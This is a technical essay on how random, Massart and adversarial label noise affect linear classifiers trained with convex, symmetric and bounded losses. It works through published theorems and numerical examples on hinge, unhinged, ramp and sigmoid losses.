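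A smaller share of wrong labels can cause an even larger error if the correctly labelled examples are closer to the boundary. With 1% mislabelled and the rest at distance 0.01, the same calculation gives an error of 99%, and reducing both further brings the error as close to 100% as one likes. In the original example, minimizing the ramp loss classifies the correctly labelled 90% correctly, because the average loss is 0.2 at w = 10 and at least 0.9 at any w that gets them wrong.

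### What a margin guarantees

The example works because the correctly labelled examples lie so close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues therefore add a margin condition. Suppose every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, and some w of length at most B gives t of at least 1 to all but a share ν of the examples. The examples with t of at least 1 then lie at least 1/B from the boundary. The remaining share ν, called the margin error, includes mislabelled examples and any that lie too close to the boundary.

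Under this condition, the error of the hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. If scores lie between -B and B, no example can have a hinge loss above B + 1, so the previous section's argument for a capped loss applies. The cap that comes from bounding the inputs grows as the margin shrinks, whereas the ramp loss has a cap of 2 at every margin.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any convex loss is at least (B + 1)ν/2, up to a ceiling of 50%, so no convex loss can improve on the hinge loss by more than a factor of two. Once ν reaches 1/(B + 1), the guaranteed bound on error is 100% again for every convex loss. The opening example, with B = 10 and ν = 0.1, is just over its limit of 1/11. When the margin is 1/200 of the data's radius, half a percent of bad labels is enough to exceed the limit.

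Below that threshold, the choice of convex loss matters a lot. The table uses B = 200 and ν = 0.0002, which means two bad examples in 10,000.

| Loss | Error never exceeds | Worst-case error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Logistic | no bound given | 2.0% |
| Squared hinge | no bound given | 6.2% |
| Exponential | no bound given | 12.5% |

The figure for the exponential loss is the largest the proof method can give, so the true worst case may be higher. The lower bound grows with the square of B for the squared hinge and exponentially for the exponential loss, because these losses penalise a distant mistake more than in proportion to its distance. The logistic loss, like the hinge, grows linearly for large mistakes, and its bound also grows in proportion to B. Ben-David and colleagues argue that when there are many features relative to examples, squared losses and losses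 that grow linearly both have a sampling error of order B²/n. In that setting, a squared loss doesn't learn faster from a small sample, so it has no advantage to offset its weaker guarantee.

A version of their lower-bound construction shows what an error of 2% can mean in practice. Take 10,000 examples:

- 9,798 positives at x = 0.005;
- 200 negatives at x = -0.005;
- 2 examples at x = -1 with the wrong label, +1.

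The rule w = 200, b = 0 makes only two mistakes, but each has a hinge loss of 201, for a total of 402. The rule w = 0, b = 1 classifies every point as positive. Its loss is 2 on each of the 200 negatives and zero elsewhere, for a total of 400, the lowest possible. Two wrong labels therefore cause a learner that minimizes hinge loss to misclassify the entire negative class.

### Random flips at any rate

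In these constructions, an adversary chose which examples to mislabel based on their position. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that random flips can be just as harmful. They studied boosting, which combines the outputs of simple classifiers in a weighted vote. If we treat those outputs as the features x and the voting weights as w, the vote is a linear classifier with b = 0.

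Their theorem covers convex potentials, which they define as convex losses that never increase, have a continuous derivative that is negative at t = 0, and tend to zero as t grows. The exponential, logistic and squared hinge losses qualify. The hinge loss does not, because its slope jumps at t = 1, and neither does the unhinged loss, because it becomes negative. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, list both as outside the definition.

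The data set has four examples in the plane, all positive, and a small number γ sets its scale:

- a "large-margin" example at (1, 0);
- a "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalisers", both at (γ, -γ).

The vector w = (1, 0) classifies all four points correctly with a margin of γ. Each label then flips with probability ρ. Long and Servedio prove that for every convex potential and every ρ between zero and one half, there is a γ below 1/6 for which the minimiser misclassifies both penalisers, which are half of the data.

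The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, but that loss fails on the same data, and its arithmetic is easier to follow. The table gives each example's score w·x and its expected hinge loss over the flips for two choices of w, with γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1.

| Example | Score, w = (20, 0) | Expected loss | Score, w = (1, 3.8) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 20 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
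| Puller | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each penaliser | 1 | 0.2 | -0.14 | 1.112 |
| Total of the four | | 2.7 | | 2.624 |

The first choice has the lowest loss of any vector that points in the correct direction. It needs a first weight of 20 to give the three nearby examples a score of 1, but that gives the large-margin example a score of 20. When that example's label flips, the loss is 21. The learner can avoid so large a loss by shrinking the first weight, but it must then use the second weight to separate the nearby examples. Raising the second weight adds five units to the puller's score for every two it subtracts from the penalisers' combined score, so the learner raises it until the puller reaches a score of 1. By then, the penalisers are on the wrong side. The vector (1, 3.8) is the exact minimiser for the hinge loss.

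The same calculation for other flip rates shows that the hinge loss fails whenever γ is below both 1/6 and 5ρ/(12(1 - 2ρ)). The second limit is about 0.052 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.004 at 1%. When flips are rarer, the margin must therefore be smaller for them to do the same damage, which is consistent with the bound (B + 1)ν.

A classifier with a free b could classify this data set correctly by predicting positive for every example. Adding a negative example at -x for every positive example at x prevents this. The data are then symmetrical, so the best b is zero and the learner again gets half of the examples wrong.

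For other losses, γ depends on both the loss and the flip rate. Long and Servedio find a γ at which both partial derivatives of the average loss are zero at a vector w that misclassifies the penalisers. Because the average loss is convex, w must be a global minimum. The theorem therefore gives a bad data set for each loss, so a learner who could match the loss to the data might avoid the failure.

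Stopping a booster early does not help, and neither does limiting the sum of its absolute weights to a constant C fixed in advance. To show that early stopping fails, Long and Servedio rotate the data so that the bad minimiser lies along a coordinate axis, and a booster that adjusts one weight at a time then reaches it in its first step. For the weight limit, they use another data set, with one group at (2γ, -γ) and a slightly smaller one at (-γ, 2γ). If γ is small enough compared with 1/C, all scores stay near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Increasing the margin on a correctly classified example then lowers the loss about as much as progress on a misclassified one, so the learner puts all its weight on the first feature and misclassifies the second group. But the same argument applies when every label is correct, so this failure is better evidence against a weight limit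 chosen without regard to the margin than against convex losses under noise.

Long and Servedio also ran boosters on a less contrived version of the data, with 4,000 examples, 21 features that each take the value +1 or -1, and 10% of labels flipped. Before the flips, a majority vote over the features classifies every example correctly. Over 100 data sets, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows linearly for mistakes. The error was higher for losses that penalise large mistakes more steeply. No booster came near 50% error, so the theorem's worst case overstates the harm on this data. But all three did far worse than the majority vote, whose error would be about 10%.

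### Massart noise and a sequence of convex problems

In their 2019 paper on Massart noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that minimizing a convex loss matched to the flip rate can learn a linear classifier from data with a margin, despite random label flips. This loss, which they call LeakyReLU, is (1 - λ)|t| for a mistake and -λt for a correct prediction, with λ set just above the flip rate ρ. It is negative for correct predictions, so it is not a convex potential and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it.

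This loss is useful because its expected value at an input x is (err - λ)|w·x|, where err is the probability that the classifier's prediction differs from the noisy label. Under random flips, err is ρ where the classifier agrees with the true rule and 1 - ρ where it disagrees. With λ close to ρ, the expected loss is therefore almost zero where they agree and positive where they disagree. A wrong prediction very close to the boundary would still add almost nothing to the loss, so the method adds a little Gaussian noise to the inputs, which ensures that every wrong prediction adds an appreciable amount on average.

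Under Massart noise, no single λ matches the flip rate at every input. A correct prediction at an input with clean labels then lowers the total loss by λ|w·x|. With λ = 0.1, one clean example at distance 0.9 on the correct side lowers it by 0.09, which exactly cancels the loss from a wrong one at distance 0.1. The learner can therefore reduce its total loss by misclassifying examples near the boundary if that makes scores larger elsewhere.

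This happens in a small example where the learner knows only that the noise rate is at most 10%, and every label is in fact correct. 70% of the examples are positives at (0.5, -0.5), and 30% are negatives at (0, -0.1). The rule w = (0.87, 0.5) separates them with a margin of 0.05. But with λ = 0.1 and w limited to length 1, the LeakyReLU loss has its minimum near w = (0.97, -0.22), which misclassifies all the negatives by giving them a small positive score.

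Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for any decreasing convex loss and noise rate ρ, there is a distribution with margin γ on which the minimiser misclassifies at least ρ/(8γ) of the examples, or half of them, whichever is smaller. At a noise rate of 10% and a margin of 0.025, this bound is 50%. Their proof treats two groups of losses separately. If the slope for correct predictions is not much smaller than the slope for mistakes, they use clean data much like the example above.

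The other losses penalise mistakes far more steeply than they reward correct predictions, and the printed proof for them has a gap. It uses a noisy group of points far from the true boundary, a clean group close to it, and a vector w at which the loss doesn't change if w turns slightly. But shortening that vector lowers the loss, so it is not a minimum. For the loss max(0, 1 - 10t), with ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and both groups at a score of 0.5, the chosen vector has an average loss of about 4, while w = 0 has an average of 1. The main conclusion still holds for the usual losses. Random flips are a special case of Massart noise, so Long and Servedio's data set covers every convex potential, and the calculation above covers the hinge loss.

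Having shown that one convex minimisation can fail, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a sequence of them to learn:

1. Minimise the LeakyReLU loss over vectors w of length at most 1.
2. Find a threshold T such that the classifier's error is low among examples with |w·x| of at least T.
3. Fix the predictions for that region as the sign of w·x, and remove its examples.
4. Repeat on the remaining examples until almost none are left.

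In the small example, the first minimisation gives the positives a score of about 0.6 and the negatives about 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the positives, all of which are classified correctly. The second minimisation uses only the negatives and classifies them correctly too.

A suitable threshold always exists. When λ is above the maximum noise rate, the true rule's err is below λ at every input, so its average loss is negative. The minimiser's average loss can be no higher, so (err - λ)|w·x| is also negative on average for the minimiser. Inputs with a large |w·x| count for more in this average, so the classifier's error must be below λ in some region far enough from its own boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that this region contains enough of the data to keep the number of rounds manageable.

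The method achieves error of at most ρ + ε, for any small ε the user chooses, in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/γ and the number of features. A longer version works without a margin by removing outliers first. This result settled a question that Sloan raised in 1988. Before this result, no known efficient method could guarantee even 49% error with 1% Massart noise for arbitrary inputs.

The result has two drawbacks for someone who wants a linear classifier. The method outputs a list of linear rules with thresholds, which is not a linear classifier. Its guarantee also depends on the maximum noise rate ρ, whereas the error of the best linear classifier, opt, is the average noise rate. If only a tenth of the inputs have noisy labels, at a rate of 10%, opt is 1% but the method only guarantees an error of about 10%. Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that replacing the LeakyReLU loss with another convex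 loss cannot bring the error below a constant fraction of ρ, so a better guarantee would require a different approach.

The method also needs far more data than learning from clean labels does. According to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025), the Perceptron needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε) examples when labels are clean. The 2019 method needs on the order of 1/(γ³ε⁵). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the Perceptron needs 2,000 examples and the 2019 method needs about three billion. Later work has tried to close this gap, including that paper and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), whose subtitle is "Massart is No Harder than Random".

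### Is the loss to blame, or the linear model?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that Long and Servedio's theorem depends on the linear model as well as on the noise and the convex loss. Researchers often leave out the model when they cite the theorem as proof that noise defeats convex losses. The paper begins with a puzzle about proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. After the flips, each of the three points in Long and Servedio's data set is still positive with probability 1 - ρ, so a proper loss should lead to a positive prediction at each of them. The logistic loss is proper once a score is converted into a probability, yet training with it produces a classifier that gets half of the data wrong.

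This happens because no linear rule with b = 0 can give all three points the same score, as the ideal prediction does. The calibration guarantee in the first section failed for the same reason. Long and Servedio had made a similar observation, writing that a linear rule must choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted rule can keep the loss on every error equally small by predicting everything with equally low confidence.

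Mansour and colleagues test the explanation by keeping the loss convex and changing the model. Their boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, can train several kinds of model, including linear classifiers, decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules. They ran it on Long and Servedio's data with four losses, one of which treats the two classes differently. When γ was small, the linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy under every loss. The trees and nearest-neighbour rules made the best possible predictions throughout.

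A tree with no branches classifies this data set correctly, because every example is positive. The more important result is a lemma that applies beyond this data set. Each leaf sets its prediction independently of the others, and random flips at a rate below one half never change which label is more common at a leaf. The flips therefore don't change the signs of the tree's predictions when the loss treats the classes alike.

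The lemma applies to random flips and to a learner that trains on the whole domain, so there is no sampling error. An adversary who chose which labels to flip could reverse the majority at a leaf, and the tree would then be wrong there under any sensible loss. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on repeated inputs, because the correctly labelled copies of a point can then outvote the flipped ones. If every input were distinct, a rule that used the label of the nearest training example would reproduce the flipped labels.

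The title of the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), fits this evidence, but Mansour, Nock and Williamson go further in the abstract and say that losses and algorithms are not to blame. Long and Servedio's data set suggests otherwise, because changing only the loss also repairs the failure. With ρ = 0.1, an example's expected ramp loss is never below 0.2, and it equals 0.2 if and only if the score is at least 1. The vector w = (20, 0) achieves this for all four examples, so every global minimiser classifies them all correctly. So the failure needs both a convex loss of the usual kind and a linear model.

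Someone committed to linear classifiers, perhaps because they are easy to interpret, can change only the loss. Mansour and colleagues write in their 2022 discussion that for such users, giving up properness and eventually convexity "might just be a requirement". A user who keeps the hinge loss still has the bound (B + 1)ν, but it is useful only if the share of bad labels is well below the margin.

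## Can a convex loss be immune to label noise if it is allowed to go negative?

The unhinged loss, 1 - t, is convex, and random label flips do not change which linear classifier minimises it. It becomes negative once t passes 1, unlike the convex losses that failed under random flips in the previous section, which never fell below zero.

Flipping a label reverses the sign of t. If each label flips with probability ρ, the expected unhinged loss of an example is

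(1 - ρ)(1 - t) + ρ(1 + t) = (1 - 2ρ)(1 - t) + 2ρ.

Averaged over all examples, the noisy loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by 1 - 2ρ, plus a constant. Since 1 - 2ρ is positive for any flip rate ρ below one half, the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. This holds for any set of classifiers, and training doesn't require knowing ρ.

### Symmetric losses

The derivation uses only the fact that the loss is symmetric, meaning that φ(t) + φ(-t) is the same for every t. If this sum is C, the noisy loss is (1 - 2ρ) times the clean loss, plus ρC. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove that symmetry is enough for immunity to random flips, and that the sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric.

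For the plain sigmoid loss, the loss at t and the loss at -t always add up to 1. For the ramp loss they add up to 2, since the two terms are 1 - t and 1 + t when t is between -1 and 1, and 0 and 2 outside that range. This symmetry depends on the ramp loss being capped at 2. With a cap of 3, the loss would not be symmetric, because the sum would be 2 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 2.

The hinge losses at scores t and -t sum to 2 when t is between -1 and 1, but to 1 + |t| outside that range. Random label flips therefore add a penalty that grows with the size of the score once it leaves that range, even when the prediction is right. This penalty made the hinge loss fail on Long and Servedio's 2010 data set.

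Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. The logistic loss, for example, is

log(1 + exp(-t)) = -t/2 + log(exp(t/2) + exp(-t/2)).

The last term is the same for t and -t, so label flips don't change it, but flips at rate ρ multiply the first term by 1 - 2ρ on average. The last term therefore has more relative weight as the flip rate rises. Removing it leaves the unhinged loss, up to scale and a constant.

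A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line. Symmetry means φ(t) = C - φ(-t), and if φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so φ is both convex and concave, and therefore straight. A straight line that slopes downwards eventually falls below zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and a constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proposes a compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex and never negative but symmetric only over a limited range of scores.

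Symmetry isn't strictly necessary for noise tolerance. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found that the squared loss also tolerates random flips. With a linear model, its minimiser depends on the labels only through the average of y·x, so flips shorten w without changing its direction. But van Rooyen and colleagues show that on the 2010 data set, with γ below 1/12, the squared loss misclassifies half of the examples even when every label is correct.

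Giving up convexity is not enough either. The same paper tested TangentBoost's loss, which is bounded and non-convex but not symmetric, on the 2010 data set with γ = 1/60 and 30% of labels flipped. A grid search found the minimum near w = (0.2, 1.3), which misclassifies both penalisers.

### The solution is an average

With b = 0, the average unhinged loss is 1 - w·m, where m is the average of y·x over the training examples. Lengthening any w with w·m > 0 lowers this loss without limit, so training must limit or penalize the length of w. Among vectors of a given length, the one in the direction of m has the lowest loss. With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w, the solution is m/λ, so λ affects the size of the scores but not the predictions.

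When the classes are the same size, m is half the difference between the mean of the positives and the mean of the negatives. With a boundary halfway between the two means, this is the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Minimizing the loss does not give a sensible b, because the loss is linear in b as well. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest either penalizing b separately or choosing the threshold afterwards on held-out data.

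On the 2010 data set with γ = 0.05, m is (0.2875, 0.0375), which classifies all four examples correctly. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks m to (0.23, 0.03) on average but doesn't change its direction.

A strongly regularised support vector machine finds the same solution. If no input is longer than R and λ is at least R², the penalty keeps w so short that every score lies between -1 and 1. The hinge loss equals 1 - t throughout that range, so its flat part is never used. In the 2010 data set R is 1, so a support vector machine with λ = 1 classifies every example correctly when labels are flipped at random, although the unregularised version misclassified half of them. For smooth convex potentials such as the logistic loss, the direction of w approaches that of m as λ grows, because the scores shrink towards zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear.

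### Half of the examples wrong with clean labels

Long and Servedio object in their 2021 note that immunity means only that noise does not make the result worse. They give a separable data set on which, even without noise, the unhinged loss does no better than a coin toss. The data set has three groups of examples, all positive. The table shows their scores for γ = 0.05 under a correct rule and under the unit vector that minimises the loss.

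| Examples | Share of the data | Score, w = (1, 0) | Score, w = (0.82, 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.82 |
| (0.05, 0.999) | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| (0.05, -0.1) | 1/2 | 0.05 | -0.016 |
| Average unhinged loss | | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The average of y·x is (0.2875, 0.1997), which gives the third group a score of 0.05 × 0.2875 - 0.1 × 0.1997, or about -0.006. When the vector is scaled to length 1, the score is -0.016. Turning w from (1, 0) to this direction raises the second group's score by 0.56 and lowers the third group's by only 0.066. The unhinged loss counts the whole increase, even though the second group was already on the correct side. As in the previous section, adding a negative example at -x for every positive one prevents a free b from correcting the error.

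The hinge loss classifies these examples correctly when labels are clean, since its total is zero at w = (20, 0). But when the penalty strength λ is at least 1, it has the same solution as the unhinged loss and misclassifies the same half of the examples. A strong enough penalty therefore makes the hinge loss immune to label flips but less accurate on clean data. The ramp loss avoids this trade-off here because it is also zero at w = (20, 0) and, being symmetric, still has a global minimum there after random flips.

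van Rooyen and colleagues had already published a milder failure, with three examples of which the unhinged loss gets one wrong. They note that limiting every score to between -1 and 1, instead of limiting the length of w, repairs it. But that remedy doesn't work on Long and Servedio's data, where the best vector becomes about (1, 0.95) and the third group still has a negative score.

### Accuracy on real data

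The unhinged loss often does better than these examples suggest. Long and Servedio note that its rule is closely related to naive Bayes with a spherical Gaussian for each class, so it should work reasonably well when the classes are distributed roughly that way. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested it with linear classifiers, averaging over 125 trials. The table gives percentage error on clean test labels for their version of the 2010 data set and three public data sets.

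| Data set | Labels flipped | Hinge | Logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio (2010) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 20% | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| | 40% | 42 | 22 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 7 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 20% | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| | 40% | 39 | 31 | 2 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 0% | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | 20% | 21 | 8 | 19 |
| | 40% | 31 | 28 | 22 |
| Housing | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 20% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
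| | 40% | 14 | 21 | 9 |

On the digits, the unhinged loss performs as well as the others when labels are clean, and its error barely rises when 40% of the labels are flipped. On the splice data, its error with clean labels is nearly five times that of the logistic loss, and it does better only at the highest flip rates.

The housing result is less impressive than it looks, because only 7% of the examples are positive and always predicting negative would give an error of about 7%. The experimenters also tuned the threshold for training accuracy. Even with clean labels, the unhinged classifier ranked a random positive below a random negative 69% of the time, probably because positives are so rare that the average of y·x comes almost entirely from the negatives.

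The figures for the 2010 data set also need caution. The paper gives γ as 1/2, but at that value the exact hinge minimiser classifies everything correctly at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Either the runs used a smaller γ or the solver stopped before reaching the minimum.

Immunity also applies to the expected loss, which a finite sample only approximates. At a flip rate of 40%, the average of y·x shrinks to a fifth of its length but its random variation does not shrink, so estimating its direction equally well takes about 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. At 49%, it takes about 2,500 times as many. With 800 training examples at that rate, the unhinged loss had an error of 34% on the 2010 data set.

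Recent tests have used neural networks, which can change the features that the final layer averages. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using a many-class version of the unhinged loss and scores scaled to a fixed length. With clean labels, the unhinged loss reached 93.0% accuracy, and cross-entropy, the many-class logistic loss, reached 93.5%. With 40% of labels wrong, the unhinged loss reached 86.2% and cross-entropy 69.7%. Combining the unhinged loss with a bounded one raised accuracy to 88.2%.

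The unhinged loss did worse in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where networks learned from pairwise comparisons which of two handwritten digits was larger. Without added flips, accuracy was 77.7% for the unhinged loss, 89.8% for the logistic loss and 92.2% for the ramp loss. With 40% of comparisons flipped, it was 61.6%, 58.3% and 70.8%, respectively. The unhinged and ramp losses are both symmetric and all three networks had the same design, which suggests that the unhinged loss does worse than the ramp loss because it keeps falling without limit as correct examples score higher. Lemire Paquin and colleagues similarly say that the sigmoid and ramp losses reduce the influence of misclassified examples, whereas the unhinged loss increases the influence of correctly classified ones.

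### A low total no longer means few mistakes

Unlike the losses in the monotone family, the unhinged loss does not guarantee that the total loss limits the number of mistakes. In Long and Servedio's 2021 example, multiplying the minimising vector by 10 lowers the average loss to about -2.5, but half of the examples are still misclassified. A single example with t = 1,000 can offset 998 mistakes on the boundary and leave a total of -1.

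The guarantee holds again if every score lies between -1 and 1, because 1 - t is then never below the 0-1 loss. But it is weak. On that data set, the correct rule w = (1, 0) makes no mistakes, yet its average loss of 0.71 guarantees only that it errs on at most 71% of the examples.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that symmetric losses also give no usable probabilities. If an input is positive with probability p, the expected unhinged loss for a score a is 1 - (2p - 1)a, so the best score is the largest one allowed, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. A doctor who wants to know the probability of an arrhythmia would need a different loss, such as the logistic loss.

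### Immunity to flips is not resistance to tampering

Random flips at a uniform rate don't change the direction of the average, because they shrink every example's contribution by the same factor. If the flip rate varies between inputs, as under Massart noise, the contributions shrink unequally and the average can change direction. With Long and Servedio's three groups at γ = 0.1, but with the third group at (0.1, -0.2), the unhinged loss classifies everything correctly when the labels are clean. Flipping 10% of the labels in the third group alone gives that whole group a negative score.

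An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage. In the previous section's example, 90% of the points had correct labels and were at distance 0.1 from the boundary, while 10% had wrong labels and were at distance 1. The average of y·x is 0.09 - 0.1, or -0.01, so minimizing the unhinged loss gives a classifier that gets 90% of the labels wrong, as minimizing the hinge loss does.

Moving an input is more powerful still, and the effect is easy to calculate:

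1. The solution points along the average of y·x over n examples.
2. Replacing one example changes the average by the difference between the new y·x and the old one, divided by n.
3. If the new example lies at distance M from the origin, far beyond the others, the average shifts by about M/n.
4. If the average had length m, an attacker can reverse w by choosing the opposite direction and making M somewhat larger than nm.

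With ten positives at x = -1 and ten negatives at x = +1, every y·x is -1. Moving one positive to x = M changes the average to (M - 19)/20, which becomes positive when M exceeds 19, the same threshold at which the hinge-loss classifier changed. At M = 39 the solution is w = 1 with b = 0, which misclassifies all twenty original examples, while the hinge-loss classifier misclassified only the ten positives.

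Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates noise from poisoning by whether chance or an attacker selects the examples to corrupt. The unhinged loss relies on every example being equally likely to be corrupted. The ramp loss is also symmetric, but because it is capped, minimizing it still gave the clean rule in the twenty-example data set.

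## When does a bounded loss provably beat every convex loss?

The guarantees for capped losses so far assume that the learner finds the global minimum, which it may be unable to do when the loss is not convex. In their 2020 paper on adversarial label noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if the inputs are spread evenly enough around the origin, gradient descent on a sigmoid loss finds a linear classifier whose error is at most a constant times opt. They also prove that no convex loss can match this guarantee, even on Gaussian inputs. Both results are for classifiers with b = 0 and an adversary who can flip labels but not move inputs.

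### Well-behaved inputs

The data sets that defeated convex losses in the previous two sections put all their inputs at a few points. Diakonikolas and colleagues exclude such data. They assume that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that their projection onto any plane has a density with two properties, for some constants U and R:

- it is at least 1/U everywhere within distance R of the origin;
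- it is never above U, and it falls quickly enough with distance that very distant inputs are rare.

Together these mean that two boundaries at an angle θ disagree on a share of the inputs roughly proportional to θ. For Gaussian inputs the share is exactly θ/π, so two classifiers 9 degrees apart disagree on 5% of inputs. Bounding the angle between w and the best classifier, w\*, therefore also bounds the error.

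Gaussian inputs meet the conditions, and so do all log-concave distributions with the required mean and variance. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never bends upward. The uniform distribution over a convex shape is one example. Some heavy-tailed distributions also meet the conditions, including those whose density in the plane falls like 1/distance^(2 + s), for s above 2.

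The learner minimises the average of the plain sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(t/σ)), with w kept at length 1. The margin t is then the example's signed distance from the boundary, negative for mistakes. The width σ sets how close to the boundary an example must be to have much influence on training.

### The proof that stationary points are good enough

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the average loss has zero slope in every direction. In general, such a point can be far worse than the global minimum, but under the conditions above, every stationary or nearly stationary point lies at a small angle to w\* or -w\*.

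To see why, suppose the current w is at an angle θ to w\*, and consider how the average loss changes as w turns towards w\*. An example affects this slope in proportion to the steepness of the loss at its t, multiplied by its distance along the boundary. Examples much further than σ from the boundary have almost no effect, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Among the rest, turning towards w\* lowers the loss on most correctly labelled examples and raises it only on some that lie close to the origin. The proof compares three quantities:

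1. Correctly labelled examples give a slope towards w\* of at least R²/(16U) - 2Uσ²/sin²θ. The subtracted term comes from the examples near the origin, and it is small once θ is a large multiple of σ.
2. Flipped examples contribute at most √(2U·opt/σ). This counts twice, because a flip removes one contribution and adds its opposite.
3. If θ is at least (4√2πU/R)σ and opt is at most R⁴σ/(2¹⁵U³), each of the two subtractions is at most R²/(64U). A slope of at least R²/(32U) is left, so w is not close to stationary.

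Step 2 limits how small σ can be. The share of inputs within σ of the boundary is proportional to σ, so an adversary with a fixed budget can flip a large fraction of the labels in a narrow zone. But σ can't be too large either, because step 3 rules out stationary points only at angles above a multiple of σ. Setting σ to a suitable constant times opt meets both requirements and gives an error of O(opt) (at most a constant times opt).

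The trade-off is easiest to calculate for Gaussian inputs and a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 across a band of total width σ. For angles much larger than σ, the clean slope is about 1/π, or 0.32. If σ is 0.1, the band holds 4% of the examples. An adversary can cancel the slope at a w of its choice by flipping the quarter of them that lie furthest out along the boundary, which is 1% of all labels. If σ is 0.2, 1% of all labels is only an eighth of the band, and no stationary point disagrees with w\* on more than 1.7% of inputs, except near -w\*.

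The same objective first appeared in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020). Under Massart noise, any sufficiently small σ works, because noise at a rate of at most ρ can shrink an example's average contribution to a fraction 1 - 2ρ of its original size but cannot reverse its sign. The learner can therefore get arbitrarily close to the true rule, whereas the method for arbitrary inputs in the third section stopped at an error of about ρ. The paper gave the first polynomial-time method for Massart noise that covered all log-concave distributions. The best earlier method took time doubly exponential in 1/(1 - 2ρ).

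That paper first proves the result for a ramp loss, because the argument is simpler. It switches to the sigmoid for training because the ramp's slope jumps at its corners, which makes it unclear how to find a nearly stationary point efficiently.

### The algorithm

For a given σ, training is stochastic gradient descent with one extra operation:

1. Start from any vector of length 1.
2. Draw a new example, and move w a small step in the direction that lowers that example's loss.
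3. Rescale w to length 1, and repeat.
4. Keep every w along the way, and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a separate sample.

Step 4 is needed because the theory guarantees only that some w on the list is nearly stationary and doesn't identify which one. The rescaling keeps w away from zero, where the objective is not smooth.

The learner doesn't know opt, so it cannot set σ directly. Instead, it runs a binary search over a grid of values with spacing proportional to ε, trying only about log(1/ε) of them. With probability at least 99%, the resulting classifier has error at most O(opt) + ε. The method is simple, but this guarantee requires on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is a billion examples before constant factors.

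### A set of flips that misleads every convex loss

To prove the lower bound, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a single noisy distribution on which every convex loss fails. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know which loss the learner uses, whereas the data set in Long and Servedio's theorem depends on the loss. The result concerns the expected loss, so more data would not help.

The construction takes place in a plane, with inputs distributed identically in every direction. Within some distance Z of the origin, all labels are correct. Beyond Z, the adversary flips labels so that they follow a second linear rule, whose boundary is almost at right angles to the correct one. This requires flipping only about half of the distant labels. (The formula for the flipped region printed in the paper does not give this labelling, but the proof's calculation uses it.)

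Let w make a small angle θ with w\*, and consider how the average of a convex loss φ changes as w turns.

1. The nearby examples turn w back towards w\*. At radius r, their contribution is proportional to φ(-a) - φ(a), where a is r times the length of w times sin θ. This is small, because only examples with scores close to zero are affected by the disagreement between w and w\*.
2. The distant examples turn w the other way, with a contribution proportional to φ(-c) - φ(c). Here c is almost r times the full length of w, because their labels follow a boundary nearly at right angles to that of w\*.
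3. Since φ is convex and never increases, the second difference exceeds the first by a factor of at least about 1/(2θ) at the same radius, and it is at least as large again at greater radii.

For w to be stationary, the two contributions must cancel, which requires θ to be at least a constant times the share of inputs beyond Z, weighted by their distance. If w lies on the other side of w\*, both contributions turn it the same way, so they cannot cancel.

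A sigmoid with a small σ avoids the problem because it is nearly flat at the scores of most distant examples, whereas a convex loss keeps rising as mistakes get worse. The damage depends on how far out the adversary can find inputs. With Gaussian inputs in the plane, 1% lie beyond a distance of 3.03, and this distance grows only like √log(1/opt) as the fraction opt shrinks. With heavier tails, the adversary can corrupt the same fraction of examples at greater distances.

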